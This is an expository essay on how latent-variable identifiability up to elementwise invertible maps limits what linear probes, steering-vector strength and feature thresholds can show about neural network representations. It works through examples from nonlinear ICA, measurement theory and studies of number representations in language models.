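# Linear probes, steering strength, feature addition and activation thresholds when latent variables are identified only up to elementwise invertible maps

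## What elementwise identification fixes and what it leaves free

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers commonly train a *linear probe*, a linear regression or classifier that predicts a concept from those numbers. They also change the network's behaviour by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers, and adjusting its strength. They add features together, and they call a feature active when its value passes some threshold. All four practices rely on more than the ordering of values from low to high; they also use straight lines, equal steps, a common unit or a zero. Identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies how much of a hidden structure can be determined from data, often guarantees only the ordering.

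A *latent variable*, written z, is one of the unobserved quantities assumed to generate the data, such as the height of a ball in a photograph or the formality of a text. A *decoder* turns the latent variables into an observation x (the photograph, the text). A learning method receives only x and returns a *code* c, a list of learned coordinates that estimate the latent variables. In work on language models, a further map computes the code from the *activation* h, the vector the network produces at a given layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish raw activations from the representation extracted from them, because the structure of interest may not be visible in the axes the network uses.

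### Identifying something up to a class of maps

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example of parameters that data can determine only in part. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is positive and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the results can determine that ratio but not μ and σ themselves. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of results can distinguish the two cases. The results therefore identify the pair (μ, σ) *up to* multiplication of both numbers by a common positive factor. In general, evidence identifies something up to a class of maps when it determines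 that thing except for an unknown transformation from the class.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) models data as the output of a decoder f applied to latent variables z. For any invertible map v, we can build a second model with latent variables v⁻¹(z) and a decoder that applies v and then f. Its output is f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z), so the two models produce identical data. Without further assumptions, v can be any invertible map, and the new latent variables can be unrecognisable mixtures of the old ones.

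An identifiability theorem adds assumptions that rule out most choices of v, and its conclusion lists the choices that remain. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a family of models as identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two members that give the same data distribution are equivalent under that relation. The guarantee depends on two idealisations, that the true model belongs to the family and that the data are unlimited.

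### Why independence is not enough

Most of this theory developed within *independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods. ICA assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent and looks for a transformation of the data that makes the coordinates independent again. When the decoder is an invertible matrix and at most one latent variable is Gaussian, such a transformation recovers every latent variable, up to their order and a rescaling of each.

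With a nonlinear decoder, independence is far from enough to identify the latent variables. The standard counterexample, which goes back to Darmois in 1952, starts with two observed numbers x₁ and x₂ and replaces x₂ with its rank among all cases that share the same x₁ (formally, the probability of a value no greater than x₂ given x₁). This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every x₁, so it is independent of x₁, and together with x₁ it still determines x₂. So x₁ and the rank are independent components that explain the data perfectly, but x₁ may itself mix both latent variables, for example as z₁ + z₂. The same construction can start from x₂, or from almost any smooth combination of x₁ and x₂, and each starting point gives a different solution.

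Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the point by showing that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the decoder. The field still treats their follow-up journal paper from 1999 as its founding negative result. Gresele and colleagues describe another way to produce such solutions. They stretch each latent variable until it has a normal distribution, rotate the whole cloud of points, then undo the stretching. Because a standard Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, the distribution is unchanged, but every coordinate is now a mixture of the original latent variables.

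Later theorems get around this problem by using more information. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) assume that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a time index or a class label. They also assume that the latent variables are independent given u, and that the distribution of each one changes with u. Intuitively, each value of u adds a constraint, because a spurious mixture that looks independent under one value must also look independent under all the others. For n latent variables, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the distributions differ enough to make a certain set of 2n vectors of derivatives linearly independent.

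The learning method is a classifier that tells real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which someone has shuffled the u's. In the limit of infinite data, and if the network's map from observations to hidden units is invertible and smooth, the hidden units satisfy

c_j = φ_j(z_π(j)).

Here π is an unknown permutation, and each φ_j is an unknown invertible function of a single variable, called the *coordinate map*. Identification up to π and the φ_j is called *elementwise identification*, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines it in nearly the same notation. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives a guarantee of the same form, with recovery up to permutation and component-wise transformations.

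Independence alone cannot determine the maps φ_j, however good the proof, because if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so are φ₁(z₁) and φ₂(z₂), for any functions φ₁ and φ₂. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) uses the physics term "gauge" for this freedom and attributes it to the set-up of nonlinear ICA rather than to the theorems. Removing it requires a different kind of assumption, for instance about the shape of the decoder.

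Some theorems prove a weaker result than the displayed formula. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that in the simplest models where the auxiliary variable is a time segment, only the squares of the latent variables can be recovered. Squaring gives the same value for z and −z, so it is not invertible, and nothing below applies to this case unless z has a known sign. For some simple distributions, a linear mixing remains in addition to the coordinate maps, and removing it takes a further round of linear ICA.

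### Order survives, with two exceptions

A continuous invertible function on an interval must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so even if we don't know the function, we know it either preserves or reverses the order of values.

A continuous invertible function φ on an interval is either increasing throughout or decreasing throughout. Suppose it were neither. Then there would be three points p < q < r such that φ(q) lies above both φ(p) and φ(r), or below both. In the first case, choose a value c strictly between φ(q) and the larger of φ(p) and φ(r). By the intermediate value theorem, φ equals c at some point between p and q and at another between q and r, which contradicts invertibility. The second case follows from the same argument applied to −φ.

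If a latent variable ranges over an interval, elementwise identification fixes the order of its values, up to a reversal of the whole order. For example, if three photographs show a ball at low, middle and high positions, the code's value for the middle position lies between its values for the other two. Identification leaves open whether larger values mean higher or lower positions, but a single labelled pair of photographs is enough to determine this.

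The argument requires the possible values of z to form an interval. Suppose instead that z takes values only in [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Then φ can add 2 to values in the lower piece and subtract 2 from values in the upper piece. This map is invertible and continuous on the values z takes, and it preserves order within each piece, but it gives every value in the lower piece a higher code than every value in the upper one. Alternatively, φ can reverse one piece and leave the other unchanged. In the extreme case, where z takes several discrete values, φ can permute them in any way.

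Gaps cause a second problem when they separate regions of the joint space. If (z₁, z₂) always lies in one of two distant squares, a code can equal (z₁, z₂) in the first square and (z₂, z₁) in the second, so each coordinate tracks a different latent variable in each square. Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the set of possible latent vectors is path-connected, meaning that any two of them can be joined by a continuous path within the set. Recovery got worse when they broke this assumption in experiments on images of moving balls.

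The other exception is a binary latent. If z takes only the values 0 and 1, then φ(z) = φ(0) + (φ(1) − φ(0))z holds for both values, because a straight line passes through any two points. Every coordinate map is therefore affine (a scaling plus a shift), and only the unit, zero and direction of z remain unknown. This no longer holds with three values, since the map that sends 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8 is invertible but not affine.

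### The other classes, and why none of them is simply the strongest

Elementwise identification is one of several guarantees in the literature, and the table lists those that matter here. Some theorems about networks trained to predict prove identification up to a linear map, and others, with stronger assumptions about decoders or data, prove it up to permutation and scaling.

| Class | What links code and latent variables | Example |
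|---|---|---|
| Linear | c = Az, with A an unknown invertible matrix | c₁ = z₁ + z₂, c₂ = z₁ − z₂ |
| Affine | c = Az + b, with b an unknown constant vector | c₁ = z₁ + z₂ + 3, c₂ = z₁ − z₂ |
| Blockwise | each group of code coordinates is an unknown invertible function of one group of latent variables | two balls moving in a plane: the code keeps the balls apart, but may describe each position in odd coordinates |
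| Elementwise | c_j = φ_j(z_π(j)), with each φ_j invertible | c₁ = z₂³, c₂ = exp(z₁) |
| Permutation and scaling | each c_j is one latent variable times an unknown non-zero constant; some results also leave a shift | c₁ = −2z₂, c₂ = 5z₁ |

These classes cannot all be ranked from weak to strong, because neither the elementwise class nor the affine class contains the other. The map c₁ = z₁³, c₂ = z₂³ is elementwise but not affine. The map c₁ = z₁ + z₂, c₂ = z₁ − z₂ is affine but not elementwise, because each coordinate depends on both latent variables. Joshi and colleagues call elementwise identification "the strongest guarantee" and write that it "subsumes the other classes". This is true of the blockwise class, once one groups the code coordinates to match the latent variables, but not of the affine class.

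What they share is also easy to find. Suppose a map belongs to both classes. Then for each j,

A_j1 z₁ + A_j2 z₂ + … + b_j = φ_j(z_π(j)).

Now vary some latent variable other than z_π(j) and hold the rest still. The right-hand side does not move, so the left-hand side cannot move either, and the coefficient on that variable must be zero. Only one term survives: c_j = A_jπ(j) z_π(j) + b_j, and its coefficient is not zero, since A is invertible. The map is a permutation with a scaling and a shift. Every such map plainly belongs to both classes, so the intersection is exactly this. (The argument needs latent variables that can vary one at a time. If z₂ always equals z₁, it breaks down.)

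An affine guarantee thus preserves straight lines but allows the latent variables to mix, while an elementwise guarantee keeps the variables separate but allows each one to be transformed nonlinearly. The scores that Eastwood and colleagues propose for learned codes reflect the same distinction. Perfect scores for separation and information content imply elementwise identification, while perfect scores for information content and ease of linear reading imply linear identification. Only a code with perfect scores on all three is correct up to sign and order. Scale and shift are not left free because Eastwood and colleagues standardise every variable first.

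The ranking matters in practice because Joshi and colleagues also list the weakest class each task needs. For binary classification they list the affine class, because affine maps preserve linear separability. Elementwise maps need not preserve it, although a reader who trusted the ranking would conclude that an elementwise guarantee covers linear classification too. For example, if two groups of cases fill the unit square on either side of the line z₁ + z₂ = 1, the boundary between them in the cubed code is the curve ∛c₁ + ∛c₂ = 1, and no straight line separates them.

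### A test for claims

We can test whether an identification result could support an interpretability claim by writing the claim as a statement about the latent variables z, then replacing each z with φ(z), for a φ that the result allows. If any allowed φ changes whether the statement is true, the result cannot support the claim. A claim whose truth stays the same under every allowed φ is an *invariant claim*.

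For example, suppose a ball's height is 0.8 in one photograph and 0.4 in a second. The statement "the ball is higher in the first photograph than in the second" is still true after cubing, which gives 0.512 and 0.064. A decreasing φ makes it false, so we also need to know whether φ is increasing or decreasing, which one label tells us. "The ball in the second photograph is at a height between the other two" stays true in either case, so it needs no label. "z₁ is larger than z₂" can become false even when we know the direction of both maps, because each latent variable has its own map. The statement is true at z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 0.5, but cubing only z₁ changes the comparison to 0.216 against 0.5. "z₁ and z₂ are independent" stays true under any elementwise map, which is why φ could not be recovered.

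The test comes from measurement theory. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the transformations that can be applied to them without losing real information. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) explains his scheme with worked examples. A *nominal* scale permits any relabelling, and an *ordinal* scale permits any increasing function. An *interval* scale permits multiplication by a positive constant and a shift, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale permits only multiplication by a positive constant, as between metres and yards. Measurement theorists call a statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity does not change under the permissible transformations. A meaningful statement can therefore be false, as "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is in both kilograms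 and pounds.

Stevens's measurement scales closely match the identification classes. A latent variable that ranges over an interval and is identified elementwise is on an ordinal scale of unknown direction. If it is identified up to permutation and scaling, it is on a ratio scale of unknown sign, or on an interval scale if a shift also remains. An unordered discrete latent variable identified up to arbitrary relabelling is on a nominal scale. The linear class, which allows latent variables to be mixed, has no counterpart in Stevens's scheme because the scheme deals with one attribute at a time.

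Ferrante and colleagues give a wine example in which the order of two means on an ordinal scale depends on how the grades are coded. Two wineries each make five bottles, with sweetness grades coded 6, 6, 12, 17, 32 for the first and 3, 3, 3, 12, 50 for the second. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the codes is permissible because it preserves the order of the grades, but the means become 305.8 and 534.2, so the second winery now has the higher mean. The first winery has the higher median both before squaring (12 against 3) and after (144 against 9).

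Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rules for decades. Frederic Lord argued that one may average any numbers, even those on football shirts, regardless of where they came from. The reply that seems right, which Ferrante and colleagues trace to Adams and later to Hand and Michell, is that the rules restrict the conclusions one may draw. Anyone may compute the mean of a code coordinate, but problems arise when it is reported as a claim about the latent variable. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI evaluation in general needs explicit scale types and invariance conditions for whatever it measures.

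### The running example: a cube

Most of what follows uses one example, in which z is uniform on [0, 1] and the code is c = z³. The cube is continuous and strictly increasing, so elementwise identification allows it. Theorems that require a smooth inverse exclude the endpoint 0, where the cube has zero slope, but allow the map on the open interval (0, 1). If f is the true decoder, a model that takes c as its latent variable and applies f to ∛c produces exactly the same data.

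| z | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = z³ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.729 |

The map c = z³ preserves order, and it takes the median of z, 0.5, to the median of c, 0.125. It does not preserve distances. The steps from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9 are equal in z, but in c the second is 31 times the first (0.217 against 0.007). Ratios change too, since doubling z from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies c by eight. The map also doesn't take the mean of z to the mean of c. The mean of z is 0.5, but the mean of c is 0.25, which corresponds to z = 0.63.

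Neither standardising c nor flattening its histogram recovers z in general. Standardising subtracts the mean of c and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.28, which changes the zero and the unit but leaves the curve just as bent. Stretching c until its histogram is flat would recover z in this example, up to a reversal, but only because z is uniform. A suitable coordinate map can give a continuous variable any continuous distribution, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, so a flat histogram is a convention unless somebody knows the true distribution from another source.

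### From codes to activations

So far the trouble has been in the link between z and c. Probes and steering vectors usually operate on the activation h, and the link between c and h can be curved too. Suppose a layer has two numbers and stores a two-part code as

h = (c₁ cos c₂, c₁ sin c₂),

with c₁ positive and c₂ an angle between 0° and 180°. These are polar coordinates: c₁ is the length of the activation vector and c₂ is its direction. Anyone who sees h can compute both parts of the code exactly, so no information is missing. Suppose even that every φ is the identity, and the code simply is the latent vector.

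Still, no fixed vector raises c₁ and leaves c₂ unchanged at every angle, because the direction that does this is (cos c₂, sin c₂), which depends on c₂. Suppose c₁ = 1 and we add (0.5, 0) to the activation. If c₂ is 0°, h moves from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), so c₁ rises to 1.5 and c₂ stays the same. At 90°, h moves from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). c₁ rises only to about 1.12 and c₂ falls to about 63°, so the addition mostly changes c₂. At 180°, h moves from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), which halves c₁. Adding (0, 0.5) instead raises c₁ at every angle in the range, but it also changes c₂ everywhere except at 90°.

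The effect of z₁ on the activation h has no constant direction, and this claim is invariant because it holds for every choice of coordinate maps. Let c₁ = φ₁(z₁) and c₂ = φ₂(z₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are any smooth invertible functions that keep c₁ and c₂ in their ranges. A small increase in z₁ then moves h along the line through (cos φ₂(z₂), sin φ₂(z₂)), which turns as z₂ changes. A single direction for z₁ would exist if h were an affine function of the latent variables, but elementwise identification of the code does not imply that.

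## Reading a latent variable with a linear probe

Researchers use linear probes for three tasks. The first is to read the value of one latent variable, such as the height of a ball. The second is to tell whether one latent variable is above a threshold, such as whether the ball is in the upper half of the picture. The third is to read a weighted sum of several latent variables, or to tell whether that sum is above a threshold. If a code is identified elementwise, a linear probe on it can always tell whether one variable is above a threshold, but it is not guaranteed to recover the variable's value or to do either task with a weighted sum.

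### The value of one latent variable

In the running example, z is uniform on [0, 1] and c = z³. The best linear probe is the straight line in c that predicts z with the smallest mean squared error. It depends on three quantities:

- the covariance of z and c, which is 1/5 − (1/2)(1/4) = 3/40;
- the variance of c, which is 1/7 − 1/16 = 9/112;
- the variance of z, which is 1/12.

The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of c, or 14/15, and the line passes through the two means, so the prediction is (4 + 14c)/15. The share of the variance of z that this line explains is

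R² = (3/40)² / ((9/112)(1/12)) = 0.84.

The line predicts 0.27 for a ball at height 0, 0.38 for a ball at 0.5, and 1.2 for a ball at 1, which is above the top of the picture. The code still determines the height exactly, since z is the cube root of c. The 16% of the variance in z that the line leaves unexplained is entirely due to fitting a straight line to a curve.

A score of 0.84 might still be considered a success, but other coordinate maps give much lower scores. For c = zᵏ the same calculation gives R² = 3(2k + 1)/(k + 2)², which is 0.44 for k = 10 and 0.06 for k = 100, although the rank correlation between z and c is 1 in every case. Elementwise identification allows all of these maps, so it guarantees no positive lower bound on a linear probe's R².

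The score also depends on which cases go into the regression. With the same code and coordinate map, R² rises to 0.97 if the photographs only show balls in the upper half of the picture, because the cube is nearly straight over that range.

### A cut on one latent variable

The ball is in the upper half of the picture when z ≥ 0.5, which happens exactly when c ≥ 0.125. In general, if φ is increasing, then z ≥ t exactly when φ(z) ≥ φ(t). If φ is decreasing, the second inequality flips, and the classifier learns a negative weight. Either way, one weight and one constant are enough to reproduce the labels perfectly, and the classifier learns the constant from the labelled cases.

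This requires a latent variable that ranges over an interval, as explained earlier, and a probe that reads the code. A probe that reads the activation h can still fail. For example, in the layer that stores c₁ as the length of h and c₂ as its angle, the points with c₁ = 1 form a half-circle, and no straight line separates the points inside it from those outside.

### A weighted sum of several latent variables

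As we saw, cubing both latent variables bends the straight boundary z₁ + z₂ = 1. A rule on a sum can lose its straight boundary even when each variable has only four levels. Suppose z₁ and z₂ each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same increasing map sends each variable's values to 0, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The concept holds when z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3. In latent space, the line z₁ + z₂ = 2.5 separates the ten positive cases from the six negative ones.

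No line separates the positive cases from the negative cases in code space. The positive cases (0, 3) and (3, 0) move to (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), and the segment between them has its midpoint at (0.75, 0.75). The negative cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) stay where they were, and the segment between them also passes through (0.75, 0.75). A separating line would put the two segments on opposite sides, which is impossible because they share a point.

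The best line, for example c₁ + c₂ = 1.35, classifies 15 of the 16 cases correctly and misclassifies only (1, 1). Most people who train probes would probably accept 94% accuracy, and they would have no reason to suspect that the rule is exactly linear in the latent variables but not in the code.

A linear probe estimates the value of z₁ + z₂ no more accurately than it estimates z₁ or z₂ alone. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform and the code cubes both, the best linear estimate of the sum has an R² of 0.84, the same as for each variable.

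Comparisons between two latent variables are a partial exception. If both variables have the same increasing map, then z₁ ≥ z₂ exactly when c₁ − c₂ ≥ 0, which is a linear rule. Elementwise identification does not guarantee that the maps are the same.

The coordinate map can also straighten a curved boundary. The rule z₁z₂ ≥ 0.25 has a curved boundary in latent space, but if the code stores cᵢ = log zᵢ, the rule becomes c₁ + c₂ ≥ log 0.25, which is linear. So a linear classifier that works on the code doesn't show that the concept is a sum of the latent variables.

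*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) draws a related distinction between two definitions of linear representation. Under the weaker one, a layer represents a yes-or-no feature linearly if some hyperplane separates positive cases from negative ones. The stronger one requires an affine function that gives the feature's value with small error on every input. Features compose if they meet the stronger definition, but not if they are merely separable. In the four-level example, every cut on z₁ or z₂ alone is separable in the code, but the rule that combines the two variables is not.

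### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe may fail because the concept is missing from the activations, or because it is there in a form that no linear function can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Nanda and colleagues' work on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%.

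If you know whose turn it is, you can convert between "mine or yours" and "black or white", so the information about colour was plausibly there all along. A stone is black if it is mine and I play black, or if it is yours and you play black. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of two binary variables, which no linear function can compute. Any invertible map of a binary latent variable is affine on its two values, so curved coordinate maps cannot explain why a linear probe fails to read colour.

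A linear probe can also fail because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes *linear representation*, where the activation is a sum of fixed vectors weighted by the feature values, from *linear accessibility*, where a linear probe can recover each value. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features along directions 120° apart, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with a positive value. The activation's direction then shows which feature is active, and its length shows the value. But a linear probe for the first feature would have to output zero along both of the other directions, and the only linear function on a plane that does so is zero everywhere.

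Garg and colleagues prove that this gap persists in large layers. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs on the order of k log(m/k) neurons, while a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k).

A more flexible probe can also fail if its form doesn't match how the model encodes the variable. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tried to read the numbers in addition problems from the hidden states of Llama 2 and Mistral models. At every layer, linear probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time, and small neural networks had no clear advantage over them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) built sine waves into the probe and recovered integers from 0 to 999 with very high accuracy in almost all the models it tested.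 The two results don't contradict each other, because the second paper probed input embeddings rather than later layers. But the first result alone would have been weak evidence that the hidden states lack exact values.

A linear probe's failures also mislead when used to rank representations. Eastwood and colleagues point out that a linear probe can predict the latent variables better from a noisy copy of them than from the raw image, although a flexible enough probe does better with the image. They therefore plot a probe's error against its flexibility instead of reporting a single score.

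### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a layer stores the two numbers h = (z, z³). A linear probe for z scores R² = 1 because it can read the first number. A second researcher, who believes the real variable is u = z³, can train a probe that reads the second number and also scores 1. Probes for z + z³ and 5z − 2z³ do equally well. A perfect score shows that the target is linearly readable, but it doesn't show that the target's scale is the one on which the network stores the concept.

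Real networks may well have this structure. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) note in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that a network can represent an interval as a curve whose coordinates include z, z², z³ and so on. A linear function of the activation can then compute any polynomial in z up to the highest power stored. They suggest this as a reason for the curvature, since each layer passes information on through linear operations and a curved layout makes more functions of the concept available at the next step.

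*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) tests the idea with a probe that has no fixed target. The probe searches for the function f(z) that a linear map of the activations predicts best, then the next best, and so on. In Llama 2-7B, it found many such functions, both for the release dates of songs, films and books and for the locations of places in the United States. For places, the most readable function scored higher than latitude or longitude. For dates, the most readable function was very close to the calendar year.

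The result for dates is better evidence about scale than an ordinary probe can give, because the year ranked first when compared with alternatives. However, the comparison slightly favoured the year. The method penalises curvature measured in calendar years, so a straight line in calendar years receives no penalty.

### Are numbers on a linear or a compressed scale?

Researchers have argued most directly about scale in the case of numbers. The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper includes the word "linearly", but all of their probes predict log₂(x), not x. They took logarithms for numerical stability, because their numbers range from two to ten digits. They therefore found that the logarithm of a number is approximately linearly readable.

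A linear probe can predict a latent variable less well than it predicts the function of that variable stored in the code, and the size of the gap depends on the data. Suppose a code stores exactly log x. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, a linear probe for x itself has an R² of 0.75. If x is spread over nine orders of magnitude, each equally common, the R² is about 0.26.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of finding a number line inside a model. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers as labels. Partial least squares (PLS) picks a direction along which the activations vary together with the numbers. They measured the factor by which the gap between successive powers of ten grows along the line. A linear scale gives a factor of 10, and a logarithmic scale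 gives 1.

| Model | Growth factor, PCA | Growth factor, PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PLS gives the larger factor in every model. For Mistral-7B, one method gives a logarithmic scale and the other a nearly linear one, although the second estimate is very noisy and the two come from different layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that simple linear probes may overlook the compression. This would be expected if the activations encode several functions of the number at once, because a supervised method tends to recover whichever scale its labels use.

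For this question, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 instead of using probes. In the layers of Llama 3-8B where the pattern was clearest, differences in log x explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for differences in x. Cacioli notes that a linear probe would have been useless here because it fits perfectly at every layer. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 values, it would fit random targets just as well.

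Cacioli reconciles the two camps by arguing that a smooth, increasing compression is close enough to a straight line locally for linear probes to work. A simpler explanation for Zhu and colleagues' results is that they had already taken the logarithm. Cacioli also grants that any such compression would produce similar results, so the distances are stronger evidence for compression in general than for a logarithm specifically.

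Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, could read log₂(x) from Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998 in templated questions, but only 0.51 in scientific papers. Even within the templates, probes trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from web text and labelled them by power of ten. Their linear probes reached an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on held-out cases in three models, but the average activations for successive powers of ten spread over four or five dimensions in no clear order. So a linear probe can read magnitude fairly well from activations that don't form a number line.

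### The objection from fixed activations

Someone who works on trained networks may find this discussion irrelevant, because an identifiability theorem leaves freedom to choose between models of the data, while a trained network is a single object. Anyone with the weights can recompute its activations, and its later layers apply fixed weight matrices to them. A linear probe is therefore not an arbitrary way to measure those activations, since it does what a neuron in the next layer does before applying its nonlinearity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) makes this argument, noting that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it could not do if the representation were nonlinear.

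The objector can also argue against describing the layer in other coordinates, because the network computes with h itself. The essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* explains that we can transform the activations by any invertible map and undo it before the next layer without changing the network's behaviour. But if the map is nonlinear, undoing it takes an extra nonlinear step that the actual network does not contain.

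Causal evidence also supports this side. Zhu and colleagues added the weight vector of a probe for the model's answer to the activations of Mistral-7B during addition problems. At the best choice of layers, the model gave a larger sum 73% of the time, far more often than under their control intervention. The objection also applies to more than a single network where theorems show that models with equal predictions share their linear probes.

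All of this seems right as a claim about the network's computation. If a layer stores z³ as one of its numbers and nothing else about z, the next layer can use z³, but not z, in one step. This is true whichever coordinate map we choose for the latent variable.

Examining the weights more closely can't settle the claim about scale, which is that equal steps in the stored number are equal steps in height. Suppose the number represents the height of the ball. We can take the height to be z and say that the layer stores its cube, or take the height to be u = z³ and say that the layer stores it unchanged. Both accounts fit the same weights, activations and photographs, but equal steps in the stored number are equal steps in height only under the second.

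When a concept has a measured scale, like height, calendar year or latitude, a researcher can plot the code against the measurements and see the coordinate map directly, without needing a theorem. Formality, sentiment and honesty have no such scale. People can rate texts from 1 to 7, but these ratings, like the wine grades, may establish only an order.

Getting a scale from the network itself requires an assumption that connects its geometry to the concept. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine similarity of their representations depends only on the distance between the values. If this holds, length along the curve in activation space is proportional to distance in the concept. Their checks on years, dates and colours look encouraging, but each uses a distance they chose beforehand, such as the number of years between two dates.

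Lee and colleagues propose that any claim about linear representation should specify the network, the layer, the distribution of inputs and the feature, with the feature defined by a particular target and a tolerated error. Under that definition, x and log₂(x) are different features, and a layer may represent either, both or neither. Both sides can accept a claim in this form because it gives the objector a fact about a particular network and doesn't require anyone to decide which of the two is the true scale of number.

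A model may not use a feature that a probe can read. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes to detect which of two numbers in a question was larger, when only one was in scientific notation. The probes were right 93–99% of the time in seven open models, but the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. They write, "Probing reveals representation, not usage." Joshi and colleagues use the word "represents" more strictly. If a probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, they would conclude only that refusal is decodable from the layer, not that the model represents refusal there.

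## Scaling a steering vector

Unlike probing, steering can give evidence that a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers add αv to the activation h, where v is a fixed steering vector and α is the steering strength, and observe how the output changes. Elementwise identification does not establish that doubling α doubles the change in the concept, or that the same α has the same effect on every prompt, because both depend on the shape of the coordinate map φ.

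### What a step does to the latent variable

In the simplest case, steering adds α directly to one code coordinate, c = φ(z), and leaves the other coordinates alone. The new code is φ(z) + α, and the latent value with that code is

z' = φ⁻¹(φ(z) + α).

The slope of φ⁻¹ is one over the slope of φ, so for small α

z' ≈ z + α/φ'(z).

The same step moves z a long way where φ is flat and a short way where φ is steep.

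Suppose φ is the natural logarithm. Adding α to log z multiplies z by e^α, so α = 1 raises z from 1 to 2.72, a gain of 1.72, but from 10 to 27.2, a gain of 17.2. Doubling the strength to α = 2 raises z from 1 to 7.39, a gain of 6.39, which is nearly four times the 1.72 gained at α = 1.

With the cube, the unevenness runs the other way. Adding 0.1 to the code lifts a ball at height 0.1 to 0.47 and a ball at height 0.8 only to 0.85. Adding 0.2 lifts the first ball to 0.59, so the second 0.1 adds much less height than the first. (The small-step formula is no use for the low ball. It predicts a rise of 3.3, because the cube is almost flat at 0.1 and its slope changes greatly along the way.)

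Both claims about strength hold only if φ is affine. "The same strength on every prompt" means that a given small α raises z by the same amount from every starting point. That amount is about α/φ'(z), so φ'(z) must be constant, which makes φ affine. "Twice the strength, twice the concept" means that the rise in z is proportional to α, and it constrains φ even if it holds from only one starting point z₀. In that case z' = z₀ + kα for some constant k. Steering adds α to φ(z₀), so φ(z₀ + kα) = φ(z₀) + α, which describes a straight line with slope 1/k over the range of z that these values of α reach.

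Researchers often build v by taking the average activation on prompts that show a concept and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. Setting α = 1 then adds the typical difference between the two groups, but this doesn't give α a natural unit, because the effect of the same step depends on the starting point. In the running example, the average code is 0.469 for balls in the upper half of the picture and 0.031 for balls in the lower half, a difference of about 0.44, while the average heights differ by 0.5. Adding 0.44 to the code raises a ball at 0.1 by 0.66 and a ball at 0.5 by only 0.33. For a ball at 0.9, it produces a code of 1.17, which no photograph has.

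### From the code to the activation

Adding a fixed vector to h has the effect just described only if the activation is an affine function of the code. Each coordinate then has a constant direction, and adding α times that direction raises the coordinate by α. If the function is not affine, the direction can vary between activations, as in the polar-coordinate example, so a fixed vector can change different coordinates on different prompts.

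This may matter in practice. *Curveball Steering* (2026) replaces straight-line steering with curved steering, and finds that this helps most where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. Part of the evidence comes from linear classifiers that score how far the steered activations have moved towards the target behaviour, so that part has the same limits as linear probes.

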